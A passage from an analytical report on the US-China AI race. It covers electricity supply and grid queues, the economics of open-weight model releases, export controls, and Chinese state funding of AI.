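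Electricity supply also doesn't fit the timing of China's progress. China has generated more electricity than the United States for over a decade, but in 2023 its models were still more than a year behind. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained some of the best Chinese models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. If so, those models didn't use Chinese electricity, and both companies evidently cared more about getting good chips than about paying 3 cents for power. The November 2026 rule on renting may bring more of this work back to China, but the rented chips will stay abroad.

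### Why American data centres wait

American electricity use barely grew between 2005 and 2023. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Data centres, electric cars, electric heating and new factories then began to need more power at once. Researchers expect data centres to cause more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

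A developer who wants to connect a power plant to the grid has to join a queue. The grid operator models how the plant would affect the network at peak demand, works out which lines or substations need upgrading, and tells the developer what this will cost. If the developer drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. Withdrawals are common because developers often apply in several places to see which is cheapest. Since 2000 they have withdrawn 72% of requests. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

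Data centres have a similar queue. In Texas, they had asked for 143.5 GW by October 2025, although the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW to all its customers. Li cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that American grid operators will serve only about 28% of more than 1,000 GW of such requests. Most of the requests would never have become data centres, and 28% would still be about 280 GW, well above the roughly 100 GW that Ostrovsky expects American AI data centres to need in 2030 if current trends continue.

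Companies that can't wait for grid power generate their own, usually with gas turbines. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly get only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of turbines. This costs more than grid power, but waiting can cost more still. On the figures above, 1 GW of hardware costs about $370 million a month whether it runs or not. A company could pay twice the usual price for electricity for a year and still save money overall if that got the chips working two and a half months sooner.

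But gas turbines are scarce too. CSIS warned in early 2025 that a gas plant ordered then was unlikely to open before 2030, and orders rose by another 70% that year. A site without a grid connection also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its data centre uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. American utilities also depend heavily on imported transformers, and China has about 60% of the world's capacity to make them.

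The American shortage is mostly of power at particular places and times. CSIS found that the country as a whole has effectively no spare capacity, because planners have to prepare for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. At other times many plants stand idle. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% through partial shutdowns at those peaks. For each data centre, the cut would equal a complete shutdown of 22 hours a year. Operators have been reluctant to make such cuts because interrupting a training run is technically difficult and idle chips are expensive.

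Prices show the same pattern. The average American wholesale price in the second quarter of 2026 was about the same as a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. But in PJM's territory, which includes Northern Virginia's large cluster of data centres, the yearly cost of reserving enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion at the 2025 auction.

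### Has a power shortage delayed any frontier model?

There is good evidence that power has limited how fast American companies can expand. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that the limit on AI developers is "not chip availability, it's availability of power".

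No developer is known to have delayed a frontier model's release for lack of electricity. Companies can prioritise training over other work, and they use expensive generators when a model depends on it. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the size of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The power needed to train a frontier model has grown more slowly, doubling every year. If one site becomes too small, developers could train a model across several connected by fibre-optic cable, although this is more complicated.

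Delays to individual sites can still slow research. In April 2026, only 0.3 GW of the 1.2 GW planned for Stargate's Abilene campus was running. It is unclear whether this delayed OpenAI's next model, or by how many weeks, because we don't know how OpenAI would have used the remaining capacity.

Morgan Stanley predicts a much bigger problem, with American data centres 44 GW short of power by 2028. Suppose AI needed 100 GW and got only 56. If training compute fell in proportion, developers would lose

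12 × ln(100 / 56) / ln(4.5) ≈ 4.6 months

That would eliminate most of a typical American lead, and the loss would be larger if AI needed less than 100 GW when the shortage came. But companies would probably limit customers' use before they cut training, and with a shortage this severe they would have strong reasons to build more generators and accept interruptions at peak times. Using the missing 44 GW would also require enough chips. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, so some of that power might have gone unused anyway.

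### Could power decide the contest later?

Musk predicted at Davos in January 2026 that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "except for China". He expects China to eventually have far more computing power than any other country. This could happen if Chinese chip factories improve faster than American grids expand. A country that is behind in chips can buy, rent or smuggle some while it learns to make its own, but it can't import an entire grid. Fishman argues that American investors want their money back within three to five years, while a power project can take a decade to build and recover its cost. On this view, China's advantage in power will outlast America's temporary advantage in chips.

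Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to supply enough electricity. American generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, and companies that spend billions on chips can afford whatever power costs. Most Chinese electricity goes to factories, homes and cars, so the forecast that China will add almost six times as much capacity as the United States is also less alarming than it sounds. BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for only 6% of the growth in Chinese demand up to 2030, compared with 38% in the United States.

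The economist Andy Xie makes a different argument in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (2026). He expects AI models to become interchangeable, so that customers choose the cheapest and the country with the cheapest electricity wins. This seems wrong at current hardware prices, because electricity makes up only about 15% of the yearly cost of the American data centre in the example. But if hardware became 80% cheaper, running that data centre would cost 46% more in America than in China. Cheap electricity would then be a serious advantage in selling AI, though American companies might still have better models.

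Both arguments hold only if China has many more chips. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030. To use a quarter of that, China would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, even if each used three times as much power as today's average. That is 25 times as many as Huawei will make in 2026.

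## Releasing model weights openly

A developer that is short of chips can publish its weights and let cloud companies and customers run the model, which leaves the developer more chips for research. DW links Chinese companies' turn to open models to the American chip controls. More outside hosting would have helped Moonshot in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed its servers.

### What a developer gains by giving a model away

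The formula for converting compute into months gives a rough idea of what outside hosting is worth. Suppose a developer would otherwise spend 30% of its compute on serving customers, and outsiders take over a third of that work. The share left for research rises from 70% to 80%. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that gives

months gained = 12 × ln(80 / 70) / ln(4.5) ≈ 1.1

Handing over every customer would gain 2.8 months. Both figures are probably too high, because many of those customers would never have come to a closed model. Few of them could run K3 anyway. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits each, and an H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a host needs about ten chips just to load the model. Moonshot also planned to wait 11 days after launch before publishing the weights, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave*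 (2026), so it kept the first rush of customers for itself.

Outside engineers do other useful work for free. They write software that runs the model faster, shrink it to fit cheaper machines and publish the faults they find. The developer can use all of this in its next version, but it doesn't automatically get back the improvements that others make. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi and sold the result as its own product.

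Foreign customers have reasons to prefer a model they can run themselves. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, and says its Chinese models run only through approved American providers, which keeps its data separate, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Thomson Reuters heavily retrained Qwen and runs it on its own systems. A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker, or its maker's government, later decides to cut off access. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when an American order led the company to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

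Openness can also help with hiring. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open release was more about culture than business, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He thought secrecy would give a company only a temporary advantage.

Alibaba has a more ordinary motive for releasing Qwen's weights. It rents out computing power, and businesses that build on Qwen may well become its customers. This probably works better in China than abroad, since Alibaba presumably earns little when an American provider runs Qwen for Airbnb.

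### From Llama to DeepSeek to Kimi

Chinese developers also save time by starting from each other's designs, the first of which was based on an American one. DeepSeek's first large language model, described in January 2024, largely followed Llama, a family of models that Meta had been releasing since 2023. DeepSeek then reworked the parts that took a lot of computing resources to run. While a model writes, the computer stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and in long documents these fill up the memory. DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, compressed these results, cutting the memory they needed by 93% compared with the first model.

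DeepSeek kept this compression in V3, and in July 2025 Moonshot used nearly the same design for Kimi K2. Moonshot increased the number of "experts", blocks of parameters that the model uses a few at a time, from 256 to 384. It also cut the number of attention heads, which relate words to one another, from 128 to 64. Hosts could offer K2 quickly because they already had software for running V3.

DeepSeek also drew on work by Moonshot, which showed that Muon, a training method that researchers in the United States had invented, worked on large models. DeepSeek later used Muon to train V4. Z.ai adopted another of DeepSeek's memory-saving techniques for GLM-5.

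Moonshot didn't need V3's weights to copy the design, though, because DeepSeek had explained it in a paper. The weights let engineers check that the design works as described and experiment with it without paying for training. But a company can publish its methods and keep its weights private, as Google did with the transformer, so some of the credit people give open weights belongs to open research.

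American companies can also use what Chinese developers release. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, largely followed V3's design for its open model Inkling. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), it also used data from Kimi K2.5 early in Inkling's post-training, the stage after pretraining. Anthropic and OpenAI can read every paper and test every model that DeepSeek publishes, but DeepSeek doesn't have the same access to their work. Chinese openness therefore speeds up the leaders too, and it narrows the gap only if Chinese developers benefit more from it.

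### What it costs

An outside host can sell the model without having paid to train it, so it can undercut the developer. According to Gordon, Moonshot's yearly revenue had passed $200 million by May 2026, which is small for a company valued at more than $20 billion. Lost sales matter less to a developer that can't use the money to buy more chips, but it still has to pay its staff. Some developers have begun to restrict free use of their models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models together with the House's China committee, found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

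The developer also gets less data from users. If someone runs K3 on another company's servers, Moonshot doesn't see the conversation and can't train on it. Careless hosts can damage a model's reputation, too. Moonshot found that some companies' versions of K2 often failed when they had to operate other software, and in 2025 it published a test that customers could use to check their host.

A developer cannot take back weights it has published. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous flaw in Fable, it can change the model for all its customers at once. If DeepSeek finds one in its published weights, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about governments, which can act only at certain chokepoints after a model's release.

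The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model. It also cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack harmed the victims rather than DeepSeek, which may be one reason such harm does little to discourage open release.

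### How many people use Chinese open models?

Most open models are on Hugging Face, a website that counts downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its records, attributed 44.2% of downloads of popular new models to Chinese developers and 27.9% to American developers, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks selected models, found that China passed the United States in the summer of 2025 and that people had downloaded Qwen almost a billion times by March 2026.

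Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model and forget about it, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. Small models that run on a laptop also dominate the raw counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove some double counting, but the other problems remain. About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups whose country is unclear, and many of these models are probably adaptations of Chinese or American ones. Hugging Face also doesn't publish where downloaders live, according to a discussion on Interconnects, so the totals can't show how many Americans use Qwen.

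Test scores and fame can both be poor guides to how many people download a model. When Kimi K2 Thinking was released in November 2025, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. But by CAISI's figures, its first-month downloads were only 10% of those for DeepSeek's R1 and less than 5% of those for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. These percentages imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, the model that had shaken American stock markets. Size explains part of the gap between gpt-oss and K2 Thinking, because the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop and K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters. Still, an American company could clearly attract many users when it released an open-weight model.

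Other figures count the adaptations people have made of open models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites an ATOM estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Counterpoint Research reports more than 113,000 models in the Qwen family. A developer can adapt a model in an afternoon, so many of these presumably have no users.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers instead. Among papers that used only one family of models, 22.0% used Qwen and 0.7% used gpt-oss. Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in this group. OpenAI's strong first month didn't make gpt-oss a standard research tool, though it had been out for much less time than Qwen.

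In October 2026 the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese, AsiaOne reported. OpenRouter ranks models by the amount of text they process, which favours cheap ones. A million output tokens (pieces of words) cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $15 from K3 and $50 from Fable, so the same money buys 57 times as much output from DeepSeek as from Fable. Many large companies also buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the ranking doesn't count that use.

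A survey of businesses gave very different results. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in late 2025 that open-weight models handled about 11% of companies' AI work and Chinese ones only about 1%. These figures are a year old, and Menlo has an interest in the outcome. The congressional investigation found that Chinese models were widely used across the American economy, though much of this use was hard to track. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner Anysphere, which used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). AsiaOne reports that a US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

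Chinese models seem to lead among people who want to adapt a model or pay as little as possible, while American closed models still seem to lead among large companies. Their shares of the total are unknown.

### Does popularity make the models better?

According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Chinese models "don't have to beat OpenAI or Anthropic" to change the world market. They only need to be useful, available and widely adopted. This is a good argument about applications, and it would hold even if Chinese models always stayed seven months behind.

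Wide use seems to have done much less to improve the models' capability. Chinese open models passed American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, but the capability gap between open and closed models was smallest that January and has grown since. If wide use made models much better, the gap should have shrunk as use spread. The benefit may take longer to appear, or the chip shortage may have hidden it.

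Sharing among developers fits the dates better. Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan all published weights in 2023, and by January 2025 China's lag had fallen from more than a year to about four months. But Chinese developers also learned from Llama, which was released in the same period by Meta, an American company that was not very worried about AI catastrophe.

The effect of open weights is hard to estimate in months. If methods reach both countries at once, Chinese engineering, distillation and rented chips together account for about three months at most, and sharing among Chinese companies is only part of the engineering. Outside hosting might add a month of compute. Open weights by themselves therefore probably added no more than a month or two. Open research could have added much more, since the three-month limit applies only if China already gets everyone's methods.

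### Why the best American models stay private

OpenAI and Anthropic have both commercial and safety reasons for keeping their best weights private. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it declined to describe how it had built the model. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, although he expected safety to become more important later. Counterpoint Research explains that if companies selling access to scarce intelligence released their weights, they would turn a profitable product into something anyone could copy.

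Anthropic has a stronger claim to be acting on safety grounds. In May 2025 it tightened the protection of its weights because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. That concern would be hard to reconcile with releasing the weights openly. But Anthropic also makes its money by selling access to its models, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the weights closed, so we can't tell from its behaviour which motive explains the decision.

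Meta's case is more revealing because its policy changed. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open release wouldn't hurt Meta's business, since it didn't sell access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The same day, he told investors that some models were so large that few outsiders could use them, and that sharing those might mainly help competitors. By then Meta was spending heavily to hire researchers after a disappointing reception for Llama 4. In April 2026 it kept its new model, Muse Spark, private. It has since released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

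Meta had warned of safety risks, but its concern about competitors fits the timing at least as well, because its business had changed more than the evidence of danger had.

If danger were the only reason for secrecy, a company could publish an old model once others had released a stronger one. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the ECI and Kimi K3 about 155, so a criminal would gain nothing from GPT-4 that K3 couldn't provide. Yet OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4, and Anthropic hasn't published its early Claude models. Elon Musk's xAI has published old versions of Grok. Companies may keep old models secret for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting methods still in use or avoiding the work of preparing a release.

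Chinese companies provide the best comparison. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all keep some models closed while opening others, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Alibaba has usually reserved its largest Qwen models, sold under the name Max, for its own service. Excessive caution is unlikely to be the reason, since outside experts gave Alibaba a D- for safety. American companies would probably also close their best models even if they had little fear of catastrophe.

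Safety concern did delay one American open model. In January 2025, after R1 came out, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open release. OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July but postponed it for more safety tests. Altman noted that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late.

### Did caution leave China an opening?

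American open models were much weaker than Chinese ones by the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the closest American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* had argued that the strength of gpt-oss showed the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that the country still lacked a competitive alternative at the price customers wanted.

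Chinese developers had an opportunity to win users, and safety concern may have increased it. If OpenAI or Anthropic had published their best weights, Chinese developers could have downloaded them and immediately eliminated their lag in capability. To the extent that fear of misuse kept those weights private, it preserved the American lead in capability but lost American companies some of the market.

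American companies could have released the weights of a model weaker than their best but as good as China's. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic already had models scoring about 161. By releasing one at 156, they could have competed with K3 and kept their lead. It would also have added little danger, since K3 was about to be available to everyone. They didn't release one, which suggests that they cared about their prices, because such a model would have drawn customers away from the ones they sell.

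There is also a serious argument against open release. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. The developer has an interest in stricter treatment of open models. Those five months gave companies time to repair their software, which they would not have had if a free American equivalent had been released in April. Critics could still say that keeping Mythos private achieved only a five-month delay.

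### Beijing has doubts too

China's government supports open models but doesn't want to lose control of the most powerful ones. In early summer 2026, the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open ones. The Straits Times reports that officials feared what Mythos could do to Chinese software and wanted to protect Chinese technology. At a roundtable in May, legal experts had proposed requiring only registration for basic open-source tools and keeping the most sensitive frontier models private or inside China.

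The rules the ministry proposed on October 16 were milder. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies, but foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology that is already public would be exempt. ifeng reported that developers would automatically get licences to publish most new technology, almost as soon as they applied. However, the draft would ban exporting AI techniques for writing and disguising malicious software, and restrict exporting those for finding security flaws.

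Until the final rules take effect, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of the commerce and science ministries") requires companies to register before they license a listed technology for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that a state-linked account said companies could carry on selling as usual.

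Six days is a trivial delay. But general models are getting better at finding security flaws, so a future Kimi or GLM could fall under the restrictions because of its general capability alone. The ministry says it wants to keep AI from attacking critical infrastructure and escaping human control. If it acts on this, concern about AI safety could lead Chinese developers to withhold their model weights as well.

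### Washington's argument over Chinese models

American officials have been trying to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from that year. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which limits American dealings with foreign organisations, and drafted supply-chain rules against their models. Security officials considered a public warning, and the White House considered making American hosts pay for any security breach. Other officials who opposed regulation stopped all four proposals.

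Kimi K3 revived these ideas. David Sacks objected that the "leading closed labs" wanted the government to get rid of their open-source competitors. This fits his general dislike of regulation, but it also meant defending Americans' access to the Chinese model he had just cited as a warning. Huang took the same side, saying that excellent open-source models "should be used" (quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*).

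The White House then tried to distinguish releasing models openly from copying them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, praised open models but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Four months later, the government still hadn't punished any Chinese company for its models.

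Listing a company might not achieve much. Z.ai was already on the list and people could still download its newest model, although Axios' sources thought listing would effectively cut off American access.

In August the White House exempted open models from its voluntary testing scheme for powerful new models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought the administration feared "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could help Chinese developers. An American company also faces less federal scrutiny if it publishes its weights, so at least in this scheme safety rules don't push developers to keep their weights secret.

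A bill that advanced in Congress in September would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House investigators also want to build an American alternative. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread because it was cheap and later cost $5 billion to replace. The comparison is imperfect because a company that runs its own copy of Qwen can usually switch to another model without removing any hardware, although the committee says that replacing a model can take months.

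A ban would hurt American users first. Counterpoint Research expects restrictions to protect the prices of closed American models, raise costs for everyone else and slow the spread of AI. Chinese developers would lose customers and some feedback, but they would keep their chips, engineers and weights. Chinese experts told the Global Times that a ban would not halt China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). They have an interest in saying so, but they are probably right, because popularity has added little to Chinese models' abilities and losing some of it should do little harm.

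By November the administration was considering a weaker rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials would then have to decide how much of the original Chinese model has to remain for a retrained version to count as Chinese. Composer 2, for example, began as a version of Kimi, and after enough retraining its customers might not be able to tell.

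## State planning, money and direction

Open release is government policy in China as well as a business choice. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The same policy covers everything from farm machinery to care for the elderly. The state's older contribution, through universities and public research institutes, fits the timing of China's catch-up better than planning on this scale, though such planning is a common explanation. Most of the national AI programmes began after DeepSeek's R1 had cut the lag to about four months in January 2025.

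### How a national goal reaches a city

In July 2017 the State Council set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It left most of the work to ministries and local governments, some of which were already offering businesses cash or tax cuts for adopting AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) counted 3,231 provincial policies from 2011 to 2020 that contained AI-related keywords.

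Humanoid robots show how the system works. In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon published their own robot plans and set up funds, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers. Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that start-ups working on robots and other physical AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025.

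Local officials have personal reasons to act quickly. They change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends partly on progress they can show by then. Many also require companies that take local money to invest some of it in the area. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and former employees of state companies, found that these conditions often lead companies to put short-term local projects ahead of longer-term research.

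The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" policy focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. It aims for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers and cars, so ordinary phone replacement could account for much of the progress toward the target.

Ministries then set numerical targets for the policy. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), signed by eight agencies, calls for 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses by 2027. Officials are also to select 1,000 model companies for others to copy and to cultivate two or three with global influence.

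China's legislature approved the national plan for 2026 to 2030 on March 12, 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). But Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese models were doing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which leaders alternate between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how strong they think China's technology and economy are.

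### Vouchers, customers and funds

Local governments can issue "compute vouchers", which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. In July 2025 Shanghai promised 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of them. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would rent about 4,800 chips for a year, enough for six training runs the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. But many companies have to share the vouchers, and a company that wants to train a frontier model still has to find suitable chips.

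The state is also a large customer. The AI Plus policy calls for greater use of government purchasing, and the manufacturing plan encourages state-owned companies to try AI on a large scale. A start-up that wins such a contract gets income and a chance to test its product, without giving up shares. But it may spend its time on what a ministry wants and neglect what other customers would buy.

Most of the investment goes through government guidance funds, which raise public money and try to attract private money alongside it. The national fund puts money into regional funds, which put money into smaller funds that private investors typically run. It rarely chooses companies itself. Headline figures often include money that has not yet been spent.

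In March 2025, Chinese officials announced a national venture capital fund, which the AI Index lists at $138 billion. That figure, a trillion yuan, is the amount they hope the fund will attract from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime. When they launched it later that year, it had 100 billion yuan ($14 billion).

| Money | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, every industry, to the end of 2024 | $1.1 trillion | Committed, but not all paid in |
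| Guidance funds' investment in AI companies, 2000–2023 | $184 billion | Estimated investment |
| "Big Fund" for chips, third round, 2024 | $47.5 billion | Size of the fund |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, January 2025 | $8.2 billion | Size of the fund |
| National venture capital fund, 2025 | $14 billion | Size of the fund, for AI and other technologies |

Wang reports that 2,023 guidance funds, excluding those for public infrastructure partnerships, aimed to raise 10.39 trillion yuan but had commitments for only 6.44 trillion, or 62%. A commitment is a promise to pay when the fund needs the money, so companies have received even less.

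### Is America really investing 23 times as much?

Stanford HAI put private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025 and in Chinese ones at $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out government guidance funds. If all of their estimated $184 billion went to AI companies between 2013 and 2023, they invested about $17 billion a year. Adding that to the Chinese figure would cut the ratio to about 10 to 1.

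The $184 billion is uncertain. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that guidance funds invested $912 billion across all industries, 23% of it ($210 billion) in "AI-related" firms. That category included 1.4 million firms, but the researchers identified only about 9,000 as AI firms from the firms' business registrations. Much of the money may therefore have gone to businesses that have little to do with AI models.

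The private total counts venture capital and similar deals, so it also omits what companies spend from their own profits. It misses the hedge fund money behind DeepSeek and the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend on cloud computing and AI over three years. Alibaba's plan alone averages more per year than the $12.4 billion. But the American figure also leaves out spending by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so including company spending for both countries would not make them equal.

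Private and state money are hard to separate in China, too. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, as tensions with Washington grew. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies also discouraged private Chinese investors. Wang reports that state-owned investors were providing 82% of new money for venture funds by 2024. A start-up can therefore raise money from a privately run fund that is mostly investing on the state's behalf.

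State money partly replaced private investment lost to the Chinese crackdown and the American restrictions. Nobody knows how much private investment there would have been without those measures, so the effect of state money on China's progress can't be measured. The $184 billion therefore can't all be counted as extra money for AI.

### Police cameras and facial recognition

The best study of state support, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), examines support in the form of data. It tests whether a company that analyses surveillance video for the police becomes better at making products for shops and other businesses. It matches 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract required a company to supply a city police department with a system that could store and analyse at least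 30 million face images.

Better companies may win more contracts, so comparing companies with and without them would be misleading. The economists instead divided police contracts according to how many surveillance cameras per person the local government had bought. They then compared how much companies' output of new software rose after each kind of contract. In effect, they calculated

effect of data = (rise after a data-rich contract) − (rise after a data-poor contract)

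Suppose companies with data-rich contracts went from making four commercial products every three years to making ten, while those with data-poor contracts went from four to eight. Both groups would have gained from having a police contract, but the data would account for the first group's two extra products. The real difference was also about two products over three years.

The companies' output had followed similar trends before they won the contracts, which makes it less likely that the police picked companies that were already speeding up. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, allowed for the size of each contract, and excluded companies working in their home province, where they might have had political connections. However, the study counts new products and major upgrades that companies registered with the government, so it shows that companies made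 more software but gives much less evidence of how good that software was.

The result is weak evidence about language models. Police video helps train facial recognition programs, but it doesn't help a language model prove theorems or write code. Language models learn mostly from text and code on the internet, which American companies can collect too. The economists suggest that health records and satellite data could have effects similar to those of police video, and the 100 industrial datasets in the manufacturing plan might as well. Such data would help companies make medical or factory products more than it would improve a general-purpose model.

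The Chinese government was also unusually eager to buy facial recognition technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest led authorities to buy more of it. The commercial products were a side effect of officials' desire for control.

### Do state investors pick good companies?

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman later studied guidance funds with another economist, Wenwei Peng. Stanford SCCEI reports that government funds tended to choose AI companies that had produced less software than the companies that private investors chose. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their software output by 500% by 2023, but they still produced less in total.

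Fast growth is easier from a low starting point. A company with two products that grows by 500% ends up with 12, while one with ten products that grows by 200% ends up with 30. The growth figures therefore don't show that officials are better investors, though they do suggest that officials weren't just giving money to companies that didn't grow.

Of the 4,115 AI companies that got both government and private investment, 71% got government money first. Private investors may take government investment as a sign that officials know something good about the company or will help it later. This sequence was more common when a hometown fund invested directly, particularly in companies with little software to show, which fits that explanation. But government funds also invest in poorer regions where private investors rarely go, so they might have come first in many cases anyway. The study could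 not establish whether the results justified the cost.

*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, was more favourable, concluding that state support for research, talent, computing and applications would probably speed up China's already rapid progress. It credited private technology companies with most of the growth, and called the way officials allocate AI chips inefficient. It expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States, limited by a shortage of computing power that even massive state support could not easily fix.

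That forecast has held up so far, but it doesn't include an estimate in months. If state support let Chinese developers use 10% to 20% more compute than they otherwise could, the lag would shorten by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 months, according to the formula for converting compute into months. The percentages are guesses, and developers can't use extra money to buy chips that aren't for sale. Wang also thinks that funding is not what limits Chinese AI companies.

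### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai got from the state

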